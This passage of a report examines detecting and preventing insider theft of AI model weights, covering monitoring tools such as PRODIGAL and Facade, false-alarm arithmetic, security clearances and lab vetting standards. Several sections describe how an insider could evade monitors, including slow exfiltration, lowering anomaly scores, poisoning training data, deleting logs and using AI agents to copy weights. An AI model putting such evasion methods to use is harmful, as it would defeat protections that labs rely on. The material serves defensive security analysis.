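DARPA's project avoided some of these problems by using records of real staff. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues report 16 months of tests on the computer activity of about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation. The logs covered emails, files, printing, web visits and more, at around 1,000 events per person per working day. Each month a separate red team (specialists who play the attackers) added invented misconduct to the records of a few users, without telling the people who built the detectors what to look for. The team added 54 cases in total, based on 28 scenarios.

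The combined system had an average accuracy index of 0.85, similar to the polygraph's in laboratory studies, but it had to search far more material. A month contained about 150,000 employee workdays, and the system would rank about 15% of them, or 22,500, as more suspicious than an average malicious day.

An investigator doesn't need to find every malicious day, though, because one good lead can expose the rest. In October 2012 the red team inserted two cases of three colleagues conspiring, in a scenario called "Insider Startup". The best detector ranked a day from one case 13th of the 150,000 and a day from the other 17th. This is the study's most encouraging result, but the researchers identified the best detector only afterwards. The best detector varied from month to month, so they combined many.

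Detectors built for a particular crime usually did worse than the combined system. One designed to catch intellectual property theft had an accuracy index of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, in two of the three cases where the red team stole data with screenshots. The combined system scored 0.81 and 0.93 on the same two. A lab that wrote rules only for the thefts it could imagine might have similar trouble.

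Goldberg and colleagues could not measure the true rate of false alarms, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were also doing something wrong.

### Google's test on its own staff

Google has used a system called Facade since 2018. It compares the people who usually open a file with the colleagues of the person opening it now (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). It identifies colleagues from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets. If an engineer who never works with the hardware team opens a plan that only that team reads, Facade gives the access a high suspicion score.

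Google had too few known thieves to train the system on, so it made artificial examples. Suppose Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a sales report. The software treats both accesses as normal, then swaps the files to create two accesses that never happened. By learning to tell the real accesses from the swapped ones, it learns which files suit which jobs without any examples of theft.

For the test, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own area. One of the four targets was AI research, including source code and model weights. If investigators had reviewed the ten people Facade scored highest each day, they would have reached only three or four of the 15. If they had reviewed ten random people a day, in a company with more than 100,000 employees, they would have had about a 2% chance of reaching any of them.

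The test assumed that an investigator who reviewed a thief would recognise the theft. That is optimistic, because Google's investigator questioned Ding and closed the case. The volunteers were also told not to take any data out of the company, so the test covered snooping but not the removal of data.

Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade can't detect someone misusing sensitive files that are relevant to their own work, and that Google relies on other defences for this. Facade was already running when Ding copied his files, but it scores access to documents rather than uploads, and at least some of what he took concerned the systems he worked on. This is Facade's main weakness, and it matters most for a lab, because a researcher who trains a model has an even better reason to open its weights than Ding had to open his files.

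### One engineer's week and one slow theft

A hypothetical engineer at a frontier lab tests versions of a one-terabyte model. In an ordinary week she copies three checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) between clusters, restarts a crashed job after midnight and compresses one checkpoint to see whether it runs well on cheaper chips. If she decided to steal the model, she could make a compressed copy of 250 gigabytes and send five gigabytes of it to a private storage account every working day for ten weeks. The figures are invented, but each kind of activity is plausible.

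| Log | Ordinary week | Week during the theft | Does it help to tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | Two after midnight | Two after midnight | No |
| Reads from weight storage | Three terabytes | Three terabytes | No |
| Jobs | Compresses a checkpoint | Compresses a checkpoint | No |
| Experiment records | Every copy belongs to a listed experiment | One copy belongs to none | A little, because researchers also try things without listing them |
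| Data leaving the lab | One gigabyte, to approved services | 26 gigabytes, 25 of them to a private account | Yes |
| Messages | Complains about a cancelled project | Cheerful | No, and tone points to the wrong week |

Late hours and large copies are part of her job, so they are useless as signals here, even though security software often treats them as suspicious. The best signal is where the data goes. The amount also helps, since five gigabytes a day is 25 times her usual 0.2, but it may not help for long.

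In a trial for everyday use, DARPA's system compared each person's activity with their previous four weeks. By the fifth week of this theft, all four of those weeks would include the stealing, so five gigabytes a day would look normal for her. The tests didn't cover such a slow theft, because the red team's cases never lasted more than a month. About a third of known insider cases do last more than a month, according to figures that Goldberg and colleagues cite.

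A language model that reads one week at a time has a similar problem. Flynt warns that when a thief copies, compresses and removes files on different days, each step can look too minor to trigger a review. All ten models reconstructed the whole sequence when given the thief's full timeline, so the hard part is deciding whose timeline to read. A simple remedy would be to keep a running total of the data sent to each destination. After ten weeks, it would show 250 gigabytes in an account that nobody at the lab had approved.

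### A thief who knows the monitor

Lab staff are more likely than most employees to understand a system like this, and some of them may have built it. A thief who knows that the software compares each person's activity with their past activity can increase theirs gradually. Another could join the team that owns the files, where accessing them would be a normal part of the job.

Kantchelian and colleagues discuss two ways a thief could try to lower Facade's score for an access. Opening the same file repeatedly lowers the score for later accesses, but the first still scores highly. Arranging meetings or code reviews with the target team also makes an access look more ordinary, though repeated invitations from a stranger may make the team suspicious. The researchers also added the volunteers' activity to Facade's training data, labelled as normal, to test how much mislabelled data the system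 could tolerate. With four copies of the activity added, Facade could still find some of it when one event in 100,000 was reviewed. With 256 copies, it did worse than random selection.

Trying to avoid monitoring can itself be a warning sign. In one of the DARPA red team's cases, someone tried to get around the logging software, and the combined system scored 0.98 on it, one of its best results. Detecting this kind of evasion requires a separate record of the gap in the logs. xAI alleges that its former engineer deleted logs, so a lab should store them where the employees being logged can't alter them.

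AI agents create another gap. Facade identifies people by their colleagues, and Kantchelian et al. say this method doesn't apply to AI agents or to the automated accounts that run software. An engineer could have an agent copy the weights, and agents may move files at all hours as part of their work. A lab would have to record which person started each agent and count the agent's transfers towards that person's total.

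### Judging the person or following the weights

Software that estimates whether someone is disloyal has to guess their motives from their working hours, moods and habits. An innocent person can't easily disprove the resulting score.

Tracking the weights is easier than monitoring what people do, because the lab already knows where the weights should be. It can list the approved clusters and storage sites, then raise an alert whenever a large amount of data moves from the machines that hold weights to a place not on the list. The lab doesn't need to know why people steal, and the method would also work against an outsider using a stolen login. If the alert is a mistake, perhaps because a new data centre is missing from the list, the engineer who moved the data can point to the approval and the lab can correct the list.

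The number of transfers could be manageable too. If 20 people can copy the weights and each moves five checkpoints a day, the lab has 100 transfers to check each day. Software could match most of them to approved experiments and leave a few for a person to review. A language model could help by comparing the engineer's stated reason for a copy with the job that followed.

This kind of tracking protects weights better than it protects ideas. A training method may fit in a short document or in someone's memory, so systems like Facade, which detect unusual document access, are still useful to labs. A thief can also rename or encrypt a file so that it no longer looks like weights, much as Ding disguised the documents he copied. Alerts should therefore depend on how much data is moving and where it is going. Anyone who could both move weights and edit the list of approved destinations could hide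 a theft by adding their own account to the list.

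## How many innocent people would be flagged for each thief?

Nearly everyone at a lab is innocent of theft, so a tool that wrongly flags only a small share of innocent people can still flag far more of them than thieves. The ratio depends on the base rate and the tool's sensitivity and specificity. Nobody knows the base rate for weight theft, so the groups of 5,000 and 200 people in the examples below are only illustrations.

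### What a flag means in a group of 5,000

Suppose a lab screens 5,000 employees and contractors, five of whom would steal its weights, a base rate of 0.1%. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% flags four of the five thieves. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 4,995 innocent people, or about 250. Four of the 254 people it flags are thieves, so its positive predictive value is 1.6%.

The same steps work for a group of any size:

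positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The top of the fraction is the share of the group who are both thieves and flagged by the tool. The bottom is the share of the group who are flagged, whether guilty or innocent.

With a specificity of 99.9%, the tool would flag about five innocent people along with the four thieves, and its positive predictive value would rise to 44%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% instead would catch one more thief but would raise the positive predictive value only to 2%.

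The answer also changes a lot with the guess about how many people would steal.

| Thieves among 5,000 people | Positive predictive value at 95% specificity | Positive predictive value at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 25 | 7% | 80% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception, recommends reporting results for a range of base rates because the true rate is rarely known. To quote a single positive predictive value for weight theft, a vendor has to guess the base rate.

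### Screening only the 200 people who can reach the weights

In a group of 200 people with direct access to the weights, a tool with 95% specificity would flag about ten innocent people to investigate, compared with 250 in the group of 5,000. But if thieves are as rare in the smaller group, most groups of that size would contain no thief, and a flagged person would still have a more than 98% chance of being innocent.

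A commission wanted the FBI to polygraph only the staff who posed the greatest risk. In its 2003 polygraph report, the National Research Council pointed out that testing fewer people reduces the number of false accusations but doesn't make any particular accusation more likely to be true.

A flag means more in a smaller group if thieves are more common in it than in the larger group. That is plausible here because a spy agency would rather recruit someone who can copy the weights. At 95% specificity, the positive predictive value would be 7% if one of the 200 people in the smaller group would steal, and 29% if all five thieves were in it.

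### Scoring people every day

Activity monitors score people repeatedly. With 5,000 people and a daily specificity of 95%, a lab would get about 250 false alerts every working day. At 99.9%, it would get about five a day, or 1,250 over a year of 250 working days. If each day's errors were independent, 22% of innocent staff, or about 1,100 people, would trigger at least one alert a year at that higher specificity. For the group of 200, a daily specificity of 99.9% would mean only one false alert a week.

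*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson) argues that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins, for the same reason. Daily scoring gives a tool more chances to catch a thief who needs ten days to copy a model, but copying that looks like ordinary work on the first day will probably look ordinary on the tenth.

### How close do real tools come?

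One detector from the DARPA project came close to 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues) reports that it ranked 72 of 98 planted days of misconduct among the 5,000 most suspicious days in a month, out of roughly 130,000. Its sensitivity was therefore 73% and its specificity about 96%. The next month, it found 37 of 44 planted days. But this was one of the best results from 484 experiments, so a typical detector did worse.

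Specificity has been a problem for language models too. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* tested two models, both now old, on 385 artificial log entries, four of which were threats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all four threats but also about 10% of the innocent entries, so only about 9% of the entries it flagged were threats. GPT-4o flagged about 45% of the innocent entries, and only 2% of the entries it flagged were threats.

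Google's test of Facade reached a specificity above 99.9%, but at the cost of missing most of the volunteers who posed as thieves.

### The National Research Council's ten spies

The National Research Council gives an example in which 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph test. The council compares two thresholds for treating a reaction as a lie. The example assumes the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which the council thought was better than real polygraphs could achieve.

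| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

With the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing it only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. The council nonetheless found a widespread belief among federal security officials that someone who passes is "cleared". It also inferred that several agencies used friendly thresholds. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, for example, only 290 people reacted significantly or gave substantive information.

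A better test would help less than one might expect. The National Research Council calculated how many loyal people a test set to catch 80% of spies would flag for each spy it caught.

| Share of the group who are guilty | Accuracy index of 0.60 | Accuracy index of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 741 | 208 |
| 1 in 100 | 73 | 21 |
| 1 in 10 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

A test with an index of 0.60 is poor, since guessing scores 0.50. But if one in ten suspects is guilty, it would flag far fewer innocent people per spy than the excellent test would in a workforce where one in 1,000 people is a spy. Labs should therefore expect AI tools to be more useful after a known leak, when there is a short list of suspects, than for screening everyone in advance.

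### Would a second test help?

A lab could require two tests to agree before it investigates anyone. If the tests make unrelated errors, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false-positive rates (the shares of innocent people they flag). Two tests with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would together flag 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of thieves and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of innocent people. The table uses the same example of 5,000 people and five thieves. Fractions of a thief are averages over many such groups.

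| Rule | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Both tests must flag, unrelated errors | 3.2 | 12 | 20% |
| Both tests must flag, overlapping errors | 3.2 | 100 | 3% |
| Either test can flag, unrelated errors | 4.8 | 487 | 1% |

The row for overlapping errors assumes that the second test flags 40%, instead of 5%, of the innocent people whom the first wrongly flagged. This could easily happen if both tests flag late-night work, because an engineer who works at night around a new baby's schedule would fail both. A language model that reads the same logs as an activity monitor is likely to repeat some of the monitor's mistakes. Checking whether an approved experiment needed the copied file would add more information, because that check uses different evidence.

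Doctors often follow a cheap test with a more accurate one, such as a biopsy after a mammogram. The National Research Council found no serious studies of such combinations for security screening and knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph to use as the follow-up.

### Could a lab know how accurate its tool is?

A lab would need many confirmed weight thieves to measure sensitivity directly, and there are almost none. It would also have to know who is innocent, but in practice it treats everyone it hasn't caught as innocent. Suppose a tool flags one of five thieves and nobody ever discovers the other four. The lab would calculate a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 20%. And if an investigator wrongly clears a thief, as Google's did with Linwei Ding, the lab will record a correct alert as a false alarm.

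A seeded test avoids part of this problem by having staff pose as thieves. A trusted employee might try to send a decoy file the size of a model to an outside account without the alert reviewers' knowledge. The lab then counts how many attempts the tool flagged. The DARPA red team's planted cases, which involved about 0.2% of users according to Senator and colleagues, served a similar purpose.

Seeded tests cover only the methods of theft that the testers think of, and the volunteers have no real grievance, debt or foreign handler. A lab can therefore use these tests to evaluate a tool that tracks file transfers, but not one that is supposed to recognise disloyalty.

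If a tool catches the thief in all 30 trials, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. Under the "rule of three", if something hasn't happened in *n* tries, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication. A tool that misses 10% of thieves would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 trials without a miss. Those trials would have to be varied, because a tool that catches a trick once will probably catch it every time.

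The rule also applies to false alarms. The early part of Flynt's simulation had only 48 innocent employees, so a model that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 6%. To show a specificity of at least 99.9%, a lab would need to test the model on about 3,000 people it knew to be innocent and get no false flags.

Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, show how much this uncertainty can matter. One of them had a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test was new, and none of the 13,000 babies screened before Casey had tested positive. Casey certainly had the disorder if the test never gave false positives, but the chance was only 1.7% if its false-positive rate was 3 in 13,000, the limit under the rule of three. The researchers combined the test's record with what they and its developers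 knew about it, and estimated the chance at 5.3%. Casey turned out to be healthy. A lab whose new tool has never raised a false alarm should be similarly careful about its first flag.

### What if a flag only starts a cheap review?

Supporters of screening can reply that a flag is a reason to take a closer look, not an accusation, and that most reviews could end within hours without the employee hearing about them. The National Research Council itself said that agencies should use a failed polygraph, if at all, only to trigger an investigation. Whether reviewers can keep up depends on the number of flags. The table assumes two hours per review and 250 working days a year.

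| Who is screened | Hours spent on innocent people at 95% specificity | Hours at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people, once | 500 | 10 |
| 5,000 people, every day for a year | 125,000 | 2,500 |
| 200 people, every day for a year | 5,000 | 100 |

If a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year, 125,000 hours of review would take more than 60 full-time reviewers, whereas a hundred hours is trivial for a company protecting a frontier model. The reply therefore works well for a small group and a very specific tool, but badly for daily scoring of a whole workforce. It also depends on reviews being short, because if each took 40 hours, even the single round of screening at 95% specificity would occupy five full-time reviewers for a year.

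AI could shorten reviews by gathering the evidence first. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts from an automated investigator to be correct. This is far better than the 1.6% in the example, but the alerts concerned intrusions, which may be much more common than insider theft. The figure also doesn't show how many attacks the system missed. Precision fell to 72.9% for the earliest stage of a break-in, when there is little evidence and an attacker's login can look like an unusual but innocent one. An insider who logs in normally would be even harder to identify.

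Reviewers can also miss thieves, so the share caught is the tool's sensitivity multiplied by the reviewers'. If the tool flags 80% of thieves and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the lab catches 56%. Reviewers may do worse when almost every alert is false. In an experiment resembling airport baggage screening, people made errors on 7% of searches when half the bags contained a target, and on 30% when fewer than one in 100 did.

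Reviewers also never resolve some cases, because they have nothing to check. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, according to a commission cited by the National Research Council, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years.

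## How well do government security clearances work, and can labs copy them?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. The draft SL5 standard for AI labs models its vetting on the American clearance form, so the American record is a fair test of what such vetting can do. The American process is thorough, but the government publishes far more about how long it takes than about how many spies it stops.

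### From questionnaire to decision

Applicants for an American security clearance must be US citizens, and a federal agency must sponsor them for a job that needs classified access, according to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, a RAND guide to the process as of 2026 by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. Applicants first fill in a long questionnaire on subjects such as foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on the form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

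Investigators then compare the answers with records and, for higher clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies also require a polygraph, even though it is a weak screening test.

The investigator gathers the facts but doesn't make the decision. An adjudicator does that, using 13 guidelines in a 2017 directive called SEAD-4:

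- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

For each guideline, SEAD-4 lists what raises a concern and what can reduce it. Debt from a medical emergency counts against someone much less than gambling debt if they are paying it off. Very few facts disqualify anyone automatically, and there is no blacklist of countries. Linwei Ding's undeclared company in Shanghai would have raised questions under the guidelines on foreign influence and outside activities.

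A security clearance makes someone eligible for access to classified information but doesn't give them any. They also need a job that requires access, a signed secrecy agreement and a reason to see the particular material.

Applicants receive a written statement of reasons if the adjudicator intends to refuse them. An employee of a defence contractor can reply in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, then take the case to an appeal board. Under SEAD-4, adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Courts may check that an agency followed its own procedure, but they have rarely reviewed the decision itself since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

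### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. Someone who ran into trouble a month after a review might not face another for years. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces these reviews with continuous vetting. When a record check raises an alert, staff confirm that it concerns the right person and decide whether it needs an investigation. At the end of June 2026, DCSA retired the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

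The figures below come from congressional testimony by Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, and from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* and the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, both by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Federal personnel whom DCSA's vetting services support | More than 4 million | Year to September 2025 |
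| Top Secret investigations | 142,800 | Year to September 2025 |
| Secret investigations | 426,400 | Year to September 2025 |
| Whole process for high-risk jobs, including Top Secret | 148 days (fastest 90% of cases) | January to March 2026 |
| Whole process for moderate-risk jobs, including Secret | 85 days (fastest 90% of cases) | January to March 2026 |
| Investigation alone, high-risk jobs | 82 days (all cases) | April to June 2026 |
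| Investigation alone, moderate-risk jobs | 57 days (all cases) | April to June 2026 |
| Open investigations of continuous-vetting alerts | 27,000, up from 9,000 | April to June 2026 |
| People who lost access because of an alert | Not in either document | |

Many people start work sooner than these times suggest. According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80% can begin after a preliminary check of their form, fingerprints and the most useful records, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A lab that copied this practice would have to limit new staff's access until it finished vetting them.

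*Federal Workforce*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, repeats the council's statement that all national security staff are now in continuous vetting. Many people in less sensitive jobs are not. Automated checks also create work for people, as the threefold rise in open alert cases shows. DCSA can search records every day, but it still needs investigators to find out what an arrest or a debt means.

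### Where DCSA uses AI

In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes a DCSA official as saying the agency was trying to use AI "to make these little tiny decisions" and then pass them to a human. DCSA (2026) promised in its June 2026 strategic plan that "people will own every trust decision". It also set a target of at least ten AI projects in regular use by early 2027, but did not say how many would involve vetting.

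The promise about people is hard to reconcile with eVetting, a service that already automates adjudication of the less complex cases. According to the Performance Accountability Council, 39 agencies use it, and the target is 68. Overbaugh also described plans to approve eligible applicants for some public-trust jobs and interim Secret clearances under fixed rules that officials wrote in advance. The rules needn't involve AI, but applicants might be approved without anyone reading their files.

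Approving clean files automatically saves labour on the cases that need the least discussion. It also means that a planted agent with a spotless record might be approved without a human adjudicator seeing the file. However, a human might do no better, since there would be nothing in the file to question.

### Vetting in Britain

British vetting follows a similar sequence. An employer has to sponsor the applicant, and the main levels are Security Check and the more intrusive Developed Vetting. Security Check relies on criminal, financial and Security Service records. Developed Vetting adds interviews with referees and a long interview with the applicant about their private life and finances. Britain doesn't normally use the polygraph for vetting. Managers complete regular security appraisals of staff with Developed Vetting, so the system relies heavily on colleagues noticing and reporting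 trouble.

### How many American spies had clearances?

The longest record of American spies is *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017), from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre. It uses published sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, about three a year. Millions of people have held clearances at any one time, so the known rate is very roughly one spy a year per million cleared people. The true rate is higher by an unknown amount, because the study includes only spies whose cases became public.

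Many of these people had passed vetting. In an earlier edition from 2008, Herbig found that 37% of those who began spying after 1990 had no clearance for classified information, so most did have one. We would expect this even if vetting kept out many other spies, because people with clearances have more secrets to sell. A fair test would compare vetted and unvetted people with the same access, but the government doesn't give unvetted people that access.

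Counting the spies who turned after they were cleared is harder, because the date someone decided to spy often depends on their own account. Several of the most damaging spies had served for years first. John Walker had been in the Navy for more than a decade when he began selling its codes to the Soviet Union, and Robert Hanssen had been at the FBI for about three years. By contrast, Cuba recruited Ana Montes before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she worked there for 16 years before her arrest. Her vetting failed to keep out a planted agent, which is the task pre-employment checks are best suited to.

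Espionage is only part of the problem for a lab. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) extended the PERSEREC project to all publicly known cases of people deliberately removing Defense Department resources without authorisation. These people are more like the employees who have taken trade secrets from AI companies, few of whom worked for a foreign intelligence service.

### Ames, Snowden and Teixeira

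Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He was in debt after a divorce and had a known drinking problem. Once the Soviets were paying him, he bought a house for $540,000 in cash and drove a Jaguar to work. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth in 1989, but the CIA pursued the lead slowly. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

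A modern continuous check might have raised an alert about Ames's debts before he started spying. An alert would have been less likely afterwards, because credit checks flag people who can't pay their bills, and the money from spying let him pay his. The better evidence was a house he couldn't afford on his salary, and a colleague had already pointed out that he was living beyond his means.

Edward Snowden, a contractor who copied a huge number of documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) and gave many to journalists in 2013, had been reinvestigated for his security clearance two years earlier. A government review later found the reinvestigation inadequate. The private firm that did it hadn't properly checked his account of a past security violation or followed up on a trip to India, and the only character references it obtained were from his mother and his girlfriend. A better investigation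 might have delayed his clearance. It's less clear that it would have predicted the leak, since he said he acted on conscience, and disapproval of a surveillance programme doesn't appear in court or credit records. After the leak, the NSA announced a two-person rule for system administrators, which would work whatever their motives.

The clearance system failed differently in the case of Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He received a Top Secret clearance even though his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and racial threats, and police had then refused him a firearms permit. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit hadn't learned of the concerns that came up during his vetting. Colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence in September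 2022, and superiors told him the next month to stop looking into it. Some people in his unit deliberately kept the full details from security officials.

The government had warnings about both Ames and Teixeira that people failed to pass on or act on quickly enough. AI might have connected the separate reports if someone had entered them in a system it could search, but Teixeira's supervisors chose not to report everything. His case is also an argument for separating eligibility from access, because a technician who maintained computer networks had little need to read the intelligence on them. Labs can copy this separation without investigating anyone's past.

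### What the auditors can measure

Auditors have focused mostly on delays. GAO found that agencies had missed their time targets for nearly every phase of the clearance process, and that initial Top Secret clearances took longer on average from 2022 to 2025. The council's figures for 2026 show waits falling again. The computer system behind the reform was due in 2019, according to ClearanceJobs, but Overbaugh now expects to finish deploying it by 2028. He told Congress that earlier accounts of the agency's progress had been "too rosy".

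Evidence about effectiveness is thinner. MeriTalk reports that in 2017 GAO recommended performance measures for continuous evaluation, the forerunner of continuous vetting, and later found that the intelligence director's office still hadn't assessed the programme's performance. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies contractors so far* reports that in a later GAO survey of 45 agencies and 626 contractors, most agencies said continuous vetting had helped "to mitigate risk, save costs, increase efficiency, or provide other benefits". Agencies could have agreed because they had saved money, so the result doesn't show that continuous vetting found more threats.

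The council itself rates the reform's progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. It measures progress on that goal by the shares of people enrolled. It also counts alerts that gave the government new information, which is a better measure, but an unreported arrest for drunk driving would count as much as an unreported payment from a foreign embassy.

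Nobody can count the spies that vetting has stopped. As with lie detectors, the people it deters leave no record, and applicants the government rejects never get the chance to betray it. Agencies could check whether people they cleared despite a concern later caused more trouble than colleagues with clean files. They might learn something about ordinary misconduct this way, but hardly anything about espionage, because there are only about three known spies a year.

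The government could test parts of its procedure, for instance by giving the same file to several adjudicators or by measuring how quickly an arrest triggers an alert. A lab could do the same on a smaller scale. These tests would show whether the system works as designed, but not whether the design catches spies.

### What a private lab lacks

Labs can buy court records and credit reports where the law allows, but they can't search the files of the FBI or the intelligence agencies. This is the labs' most serious disadvantage against a planted agent who applies under a real name. A counter-intelligence file might contain a report that the applicant's university supervisor recruits for a foreign intelligence service. The government won't have such a report on most agents, but a lab has no way to find out when it does.

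A lab also has weaker ways to make people tell the truth. It can reject or later dismiss someone who lies on its form, but the lie isn't normally a federal crime, as it would be on a clearance form. A planted agent who expects to leave the country after stealing the weights may not care about being dismissed.

Finally, a lab can't compel outsiders to help. Banks and former employers can ignore its questions, and the lab can't obtain a search warrant. Government investigators also rely on consent for much of their work, but they can make consent a condition of access. After the Ames case, Congress required people with access to classified information to let investigators see their financial and travel records. The FBI can also take over if a routine check turns into a criminal inquiry.

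Government clearances wouldn't solve all of this even if labs could get them. They are for citizens who need classified information, while labs employ many foreign researchers, and export controls may also restrict what those researchers can access. Model weights are generally a company's property rather than classified material. A lab with a classified government contract could have some staff cleared for that work, but it would normally learn only whether they were eligible, not what investigators found.

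Labs have some advantages of their own. They may need to vet only a few dozen people for the most sensitive jobs, and they can see what those people do on company systems. They can also move someone away from the weights without firing them, which is a much smaller penalty than losing a clearance in a career that depends on one.

### Five sensitivity levels for AI labs

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose what they call the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearances. It has five tiers, called sensitivity levels (SenLs). The lab checks everyone's disclosure form, the "Private SF-86", against sources it can lawfully use.

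| Level | Vetting | Duties of the person | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (basic corporate access) | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Standard confidentiality agreement; accepts monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Same as SenL-1 | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reports foreign contacts; faces limits on second jobs | Between 18 and 13 months |
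| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and referees | Also gives notice of travel; accepts two-person approval for critical operations | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Also interviews with the person and referees | Also follows special rules for custodians; faces restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

The draft gives exact rescreening intervals only for the lowest and highest levels and says that rescreening becomes more frequent in between. Moving to a higher-level role or a warning from monitoring also triggers rescreening. Monitoring consists of periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lower levels, and of intensive monitoring of the person's work on the systems that hold the weights at SenL-5.

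The reporting duties that come with a clearance could be more useful than the background checks. Ding would have had to declare his job offer, his Shanghai company and his trips to China, and proof that he had left any of these out would have been reason enough to remove his access.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and say that labs may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with the government or new legal powers to reach adequate security against the most capable states. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens and overseas staff to an equivalent standard, and whether the planned monitoring is feasible in US states such as California and Illinois. To depend less on accurate vetting, the draft requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in the two-person approval of any operation on the weights. Only people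 at that level may enter rooms with protected systems unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

The private questionnaires would also create a new target for spy agencies, because a file of employees' debts, relatives and foreign contacts would help them choose whom to approach.

### NSPM-11 and government help with vetting

The US government may help AI companies vet their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and better security for data centres.

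The memorandum doesn't specify which staff the government would vet, what standard it would apply or whether an employee could appeal. It creates no new legal powers, so agencies could share only what existing law allows. They could meet the deadline with partnerships that involved no vetting.

It isn't publicly clear whether any lab has received help with vetting since the deadline passed. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, because the government has kept much of its other work with AI companies secret. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new process for advanced AI remained confidential. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in voluntary model testing but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models,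 top official says*).

The government could probably help most by checking the names of the 20 or so people who can copy a lab's weights against intelligence files, at the lab's request and with their consent. This would address the one weakness that a lab can't fix with money or better software. But if the government said only "don't give this person access" and kept its reasons classified, the lab couldn't judge whether the government had confused two people with the same name, and the employee couldn't correct such a mistake.

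## What does United States law allow an employer to do?

Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them, or take away their access to model weights, without proving that they did anything wrong. Employment law mainly restricts how the employer can investigate people, and forbids acting for some reasons, such as a person's ancestry. A lab that vaguely suspects an engineer can usually move them to other work, but it can't make them take a polygraph to test that suspicion.

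### Lie detectors

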